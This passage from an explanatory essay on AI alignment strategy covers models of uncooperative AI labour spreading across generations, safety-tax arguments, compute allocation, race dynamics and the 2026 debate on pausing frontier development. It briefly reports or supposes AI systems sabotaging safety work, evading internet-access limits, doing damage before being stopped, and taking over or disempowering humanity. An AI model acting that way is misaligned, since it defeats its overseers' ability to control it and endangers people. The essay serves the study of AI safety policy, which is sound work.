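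Changes to the human side alone, such as less leakage from human work or a lower uncooperative share at the start, delay the rise but don't change the long-run share, because human work eventually becomes a tiny part of the total. AI's relative productivity at finding problems doesn't affect the long-run result either, but that is partly because Johnston estimates the long-run level of detection directly instead of calculating it from AI's productivity.

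Any one of these changes would bring the uncooperative share below 10%, the level above which Johnston calls a path high-risk:

- AI work leaks about half as much as he estimates
- uncooperative labour reproduces less than 70% as well as cooperative labour
- detection gets about three times as much effort, or proves about three times as effective
- developers fix known problems about six times as fast.

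However quickly developers make repairs, the share stays at about 8% or more, because they can fix only what they have found. Johnston concludes that AI companies are spending too little on safety and suggests they spend roughly three times as much.

The speed of AI progress cancels out of the equations, as it does in the simple model of equal speed-up. At Johnston's central estimate of that speed, AI labour overtakes human labour in about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later. Nothing special happens in the model when AI takes over most of the work, so a company could reach the handover in good shape and still lose control afterwards.

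All of these numbers are uncertain. Johnston took 2.5% as the observed rate of misbehaviour, based on tests and monitoring by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He assumed that developers detect half of all misbehaviour, so his estimate of the true rate is 5%, with a range from 1% to 67%. He had no direct measurement of leakage, so he chose a value that would reproduce today's 5% and used it for both humans and AI. When he drew the uncertain values at random from ranges he considered plausible, the share ended below 10% in 35% of cases.

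The most important assumption is probably that misbehaviour reproduces itself. Johnston acknowledges that most of it doesn't today, and that assuming all of it does is a crude way to allow for a change he expects. He estimates that if only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. The 25% figure is therefore better read as what could happen if misbehaviour starts to pass easily from one generation of AI to the next, and researchers can look for signs that this is happening.

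The model also leaves out factors that could change the result in either direction. It keeps leakage constant, although more capable systems with more ambitious goals might leak more. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Johnston compares with his model, one generation tries to align the next and fails, and nearly all of the new system's work becomes uncooperative. With leakage set to 0.9 to represent that case, even a thirtyfold improvement in both detection and repair leaves the share just over 10%. The model assumes that companies never change their policies, though a real company might move staff to safety work if misbehaviour rose. Johnston doesn't trust the model's predictions once uncooperative labour is a large part of the total, because the uncooperative AIs might then openly attack the cooperative side.

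Companies could watch for a rise in observed misbehaviour, but EleutherAI's results suggest that this is only partly reliable. Of the simulated paths on which observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, 60% end below 10%, compared with 29% of the paths on which it is higher. For every good path, there is a bad one on which observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's level.

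Johnston proposes keeping old models and testing them again with newer audits. Anthropic's published results already show newer audits finding more misbehaviour in the same models. Johnston's model predicts this, but so would almost any account in which auditing improves. If later audits eventually stopped finding more, researchers could estimate how much the original audit had missed, but only after the old model had helped to build its successors.

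## Changing the outcome by shifting effort or slowing capabilities

If AI helps capabilities research more than alignment research, alignment will fall further behind unless people intervene. They can give alignment a larger share of the AI labour and computing power, or they can slow capabilities work. Either would make the path on the graph steeper, which AI can't do if it helps both kinds of research equally.

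### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two competing feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use AI to build more capable AI, which helps them build the next system faster. In the safety loop, they use safe AI systems to make more capable systems safe, then use those systems in the same way. People can speed up the safety loop until it outpaces the capabilities loop, or they can restrain the capabilities loop. Carlsmith expects that if alignment research still depended on human labour while capabilities research did not, AI would quickly become too capable to control unless people held capabilities back for a long time.

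Alignment research is only one part of the safety loop. AI could also find security holes that a rogue system might use, forecast which capabilities will be dangerous, or help rival countries verify that neither is breaking an agreement. Some of this work is much easier to check than conceptual alignment research. For example, a forecast about next month's tests can soon be compared with the results. A company could therefore get a lot of help from AI that is poor at judging alignment methods. But better security and treaties mostly provide more time to solve alignment, and somebody still has to solve it.

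Carlsmith thinks a period he calls the "sweet spot" may be especially valuable. In this period, AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If developers can agree to only a limited pause, he sees good reason to use it then. Suppose AI makes alignment research 1.5 times as fast now and will make it ten times as fast in a few years. A one-year pause now would yield as much research as humans alone could do in 18 months, while the same pause later would yield ten years' worth. If developers waited even longer, they would be relying on systems that could take over if misaligned.

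He concedes several objections to this. The amount of restraint may not be fixed, because an early pause could make later ones easier by giving governments practice and putting inspection equipment in place. People who race ahead while promising to stop at the last moment also invite scepticism. The sweet spot is more dangerous than any earlier period, because precautions may be the only thing that stops the AI from taking over. It may also be too short to matter, or it may not exist, because AI could become able to take over before it becomes very useful for safety. Even if it exists, people may fail to get useful work out of the AI.

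These objections are better reasons to prepare for a pause early than to use it early. Governments can build inspection systems and rehearse short pauses now, and save the long pause until AI can do more useful work during it. But timing is harder with several developers. One reader of the essay pointed out that each has its own level of capability and safety, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith left this out to keep his picture simple.

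In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he stresses that time still matters even if AI systems do all the alignment work, because they need time to do it too.

### Where the safety tax peaks

Cotton-Barratt has a related view about which period is most dangerous. Progress in most technologies doesn't change how fast people can do safety research. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone study their safety. But AI can do research, so the safety tax depends partly on which kind of research people automate first.

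For example, suppose a system needs one unit of safety work for every four units of capabilities work. If each unit costs 1, the tax is 25%. If AI then cuts the cost of capabilities work to a tenth and the cost of safety work to a half, the capabilities work costs 0.4 and the safety work costs 0.5, so the tax rises to 125%. If the two reductions were swapped, the tax would fall to 5%.

Cotton-Barratt places the peak at mild to moderate superintelligence because he expects the tax to be lower before and after. He thinks systems about as smart as humans would find it hard to build up a power base or to run a secret AI laboratory with enough computing power. They might hide inside an existing company instead, but the company would have far more power and could watch for them. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, he expects people and AI systems to have worked out much of the theory and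 practice of aligning it. The danger should also be clearer by then, which would make it easier for developers to agree to accept a high tax.

In the middle period, AI might automate some research fields to a superhuman level while barely helping with others. Before then, automation progresses at human speed, so no field can get very far ahead. Afterwards, AI should be good at automating everything. Cotton-Barratt thinks capabilities research is likely to get ahead in the middle period, because it has better measures of success and needs less philosophical judgement.

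Cotton-Barratt admits that the argument about uneven automation could also favour safety. His reason for expecting low risk early on depends on companies watching their systems closely, and the Hugging Face incident is a warning that agents can do serious damage before anyone stops them. The expected fall in the tax is even less certain, because it assumes that alignment methods will keep working as systems improve, and a new kind of AI could make them obsolete. If the middle period lasts only a few months, people may also end it with methods that are convincing but don't work. Cotton-Barratt says he would rather be wrong than vague, and he isn't very confident in his picture.

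If he is right, governments should prepare to coordinate before the peak, because by then there may be no time to negotiate. Developers could also reduce the tax by applying expensive safeguards only to dangerous actions. If one action in a thousand could cause a catastrophe, and safeguards make that action a hundred times as expensive, total running costs rise by about 10%. This requires developers to recognise the dangerous actions, and it doesn't reduce the research needed to invent the safeguards.

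### What a developer's lead could buy

Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much alignment research a careful developer could do by stopping capabilities work while it was ahead. He made these assumptions:

- The developer keeps its lead over its rivals until a more capable model would pose a significant risk of takeover. It then stops all capabilities work and puts everything into alignment.
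- It trained its latest model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. The same chips can run enough copies of the model to produce about 23 million tokens (short pieces of text) a second.
- Each copy produces 50 tokens a second.
- It takes 100 tokens to make as much progress as a human researcher makes in one second, and the AI can produce them in ten parallel streams of ten tokens.
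- The model is safe enough to do this work.

At 50 tokens a second, a stream of ten takes a fifth of a second, so the AI works five times as fast as a human. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, which makes it 15 times as fast overall. Each simulated researcher uses ten streams, or 500 tokens a second, so the chips can run

23,000,000 / 500 = 46,000 researchers

Finnveden's own figure is 15,000, because he included the longer working day in the speed but left it out of the total amount of work. Even with his figure, each month of lead provides the equivalent of 15,000 researchers working for 15 months, or nearly 19,000 researcher-years. A field of 300 people would need more than 60 years to do the same amount of work.

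Work that has to happen in sequence gains much less. A six-month lead allows only seven and a half years of it, however many copies the developer runs. One of the 25-year pieces in Soares's example would take 20 months, assuming AI could do it at all.

Several of the assumptions are out of date. Companies have installed far more chips since early 2023, so a developer could run many more copies. Finnveden also based the model's size on a rule for training on text, but reinforcement learning is now a much bigger part of training. He "more-or-less made up" the figure of 100 tokens, and researchers could now replace it with measurements of real AI agents. The figure would probably vary widely by task, since agents have done much better on scored alignment problems than on open-ended research.

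The calculation also leaves no chips for experiments. Using half the chips to train and test models would halve the number of AI researchers that could run. Human review may be a tighter limit, because a few hundred people can't check the work of tens of thousands of AI researchers.

Finnveden also worried about the careful developer's lead. If a thief copied its model, the lead would disappear at once, and the developer would mainly have helped a careless one. The developer might also be unable to pay for training without selling its best models, which could reveal how it made them. He thought AI could do enough alignment research to save an otherwise hopeless situation, but that a collective slowdown would be much safer than relying on AI to do so under a short deadline.

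### Moving computing power to alignment

A developer can also shift effort to alignment without stopping capabilities work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company with an assumed compute split of 50% for capabilities research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. One leading AI company's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, but they don't show how much went to safety.

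Public targets are much higher than 5%, though they cover different things. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023. Gan cites a proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use, which includes more than alignment.

Because the safety share is so small, a modest transfer could have a large effect. Moving five percentage points from capabilities to safety would double the safety share and cut capabilities research by only a tenth. If progress were proportional to compute, alignment research would make about 2.2 times as much progress for each unit of capabilities progress. But Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. He also assumes diminishing returns to compute in capabilities research.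 On those assumptions, the gain is only about 27%. A 2.2-fold gain would be enough in the earlier example where alignment had to speed up twice as much as capabilities from year 5, but a 27% gain would not.

The company could instead take the compute from its customers. In the model, giving up services worth about two months of normal use cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Spending the extra compute early helps because what researchers learn then makes every later model safer. At this level of sacrifice, rules that also slow capabilities research lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. Slowing research becomes more attractive when customers have already given up a lot, because each further cut in services hurts them more.

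In this model, as in Gan's earlier one, better AI doesn't speed up safety research, so these figures may understate the value of extra compute. A rule for splitting compute between safety and capabilities research would also be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but telling the two kinds of research apart is much harder, especially when the same experiment serves both.

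### Spending safety on capability

Developers may respond to better alignment by building more dangerous systems. Economists call this risk compensation, and the standard example is a driver who goes faster because the car has seat belts. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay about how large the effect could be, works through a simple case. If S is the amount of safety work and C is how capable the company makes its AI, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

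P = e^(−C/S)

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the company, and survival is worth C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The company chooses C to make e^(−C/S) × (C + k) as large as possible, which gives

C = S − k

If S is no greater than k, the company builds nothing and survival is certain. If S is greater than k, the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises because better safety makes it worthwhile to build systems the company would otherwise not have built. The table uses k = 1.

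| Safety work, S | Capability chosen | Chance of survival | Chance if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |

If k is zero, the chance of survival is about 37% no matter how much safety work is done. In the last column, the company's capability is capped. Once the company reaches the cap, it can't use extra safety to build anything stronger, so safety work starts to reduce the risk again.

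One reader objected that AI companies weren't holding back much for safety reasons, so they had little caution to relax if alignment improved. The essay's author agreed that this was probably true then, but expected it to change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that safety concerns now sometimes hold companies back. A better alignment method might have let the company release that model, which would have increased both the benefits and the number of ways it could do harm.

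The formula is an extreme case, and a more detailed model gives a smaller effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for a commercial prize. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies didn't react. But they raise the share of compute they use for capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, the companies' response cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

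AI assistance that speeds up alignment may therefore reduce risk by less than it seems to. This is less likely with tests that reveal danger than with methods that remove it, because bad test results give a company a reason to slow down. A legal limit on capability would also prevent the company from offsetting the reduction in risk by building more capable systems.

### One developer or all of them

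In Gan's model of the race, each company bears only a third of the danger it adds but gains the full benefit of getting ahead. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen his earlier scenario from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. If only one company followed the rule, its rivals would reduce their capabilities research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This reduction is about 27% of the one the common rule would achieve.

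A common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4% if the assumed chance at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan also found that if companies published every capabilities discovery immediately, their race would slow to the common pace, because nobody could get ahead. Real companies keep some research private, and open publication would help foreign rivals too.

A company that slows down alone might not stay careful for long. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a game chose the unsafe option more often than people who were ahead. The game is far simpler than running an AI company, but the result suggests that a careful leader might take more risks after losing its lead.

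Slowing research also delays progress less than one might expect. Halving the share of compute used for capabilities delays the end of Gan's 18-month period by only about four months, because the total supply of compute keeps growing. The same growth reduces the benefit of a full pause because, as Gan points out, a company that stops while its supply grows will progress faster when it starts again. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left idle under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. People would need to continue alignment research during the pause and limit either the growth in compute or how quickly capabilities work could resume.

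Critics of pausing doubt that enough countries would join. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, its author predicts that governments would either go ahead with too small a coalition or give up on the idea. Soares worries instead that a pause will come too late. He expects very little time once developers are close to dangerous AI, because several groups will make the same discoveries at about the same time, secrets will leak, and excited researchers will convince themselves that it is safe to continue.

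### The case for a long halt

MIRI's leaders think a short pause followed by automated alignment research wouldn't work. According to Carlsmith, citing a statement from early 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They think it should first make people smarter, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to them. Since this would probably take a long time, the world would need to stop developing more capable AI in the meantime.

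This view rests on the claim that AI labour will be useless or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, say that plans to align AI with the help of AI put things in the wrong order, because they assume at some point that the AI is already aligned, without explaining who aligned it.

Carlsmith takes three versions of the worry seriously. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, AI systems that want power may sabotage safety work while helping with capabilities, and any AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. But he is optimistic enough about automated alignment research, and doubtful enough about long global pauses, that he wants strong evidence before giving up on AI help. He thinks giving up on it now would be "extremely foolish".

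AI systems that weren't capable of taking over have already found training methods that reduce several kinds of bad behaviour, so the claim that AI can't help at all looks too strong. MIRI's case is much stronger when it comes to judging whether a method will work on a superintelligence, because nobody has shown that AI help makes people's answers to that question more reliable. A long halt would also allow the years needed for work that has to be done in sequence, which a burst of AI labour may not.

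But a halt lasting decades would need support from every country capable of building advanced AI, and someone would have to enforce it through many changes of government. It would also depend on human enhancement working. Carlsmith notes that AI could speed up the brain research that enhancement requires, so even MIRI's plan might benefit from limited AI systems if people could use them safely. A halt that allowed such systems would have to clearly distinguish them from the ones it banned.

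### Pacing in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later put the number above 1,300. One of the institute's own 23 recommendations is that the United States and China prepare ways to verify an agreement about automated AI research.

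The letter asks for the ability to slow down, which people could support even if they don't want to use it yet. The AI Futures Project goes further and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or in the whole world, build AI above a specified level of capability. Its proposals for the United States include minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. It also suggests that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap that risk. The project judges that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

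OpenAI argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* in June 2026 that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. This is partly supported by Gan's model, in which one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But a company can also use this argument to justify continuing until somebody else acts.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it announced another pause for its most capable models, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

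These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop expensive training when it sees a specific danger. But the companies paused mainly to contain their systems, and none did so to let alignment research catch up with capabilities. A pause of a few weeks could help alignment research catch up only if the company moved a lot of people and computing power to it during the pause.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety research. Raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies race harder in response.

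Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for slowing development enough to gain an extra year or two for safety research. He doubts anyone could persuade rival countries to stop altogether, because advanced AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce the agreement. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays the most capable system by a year cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, even if AI doesn't speed up safety research. If AI researchers worked 15 times as fast as humans, as Finnveden assumed, each extra year would give them time for 15 years of work that has to be done in sequence.
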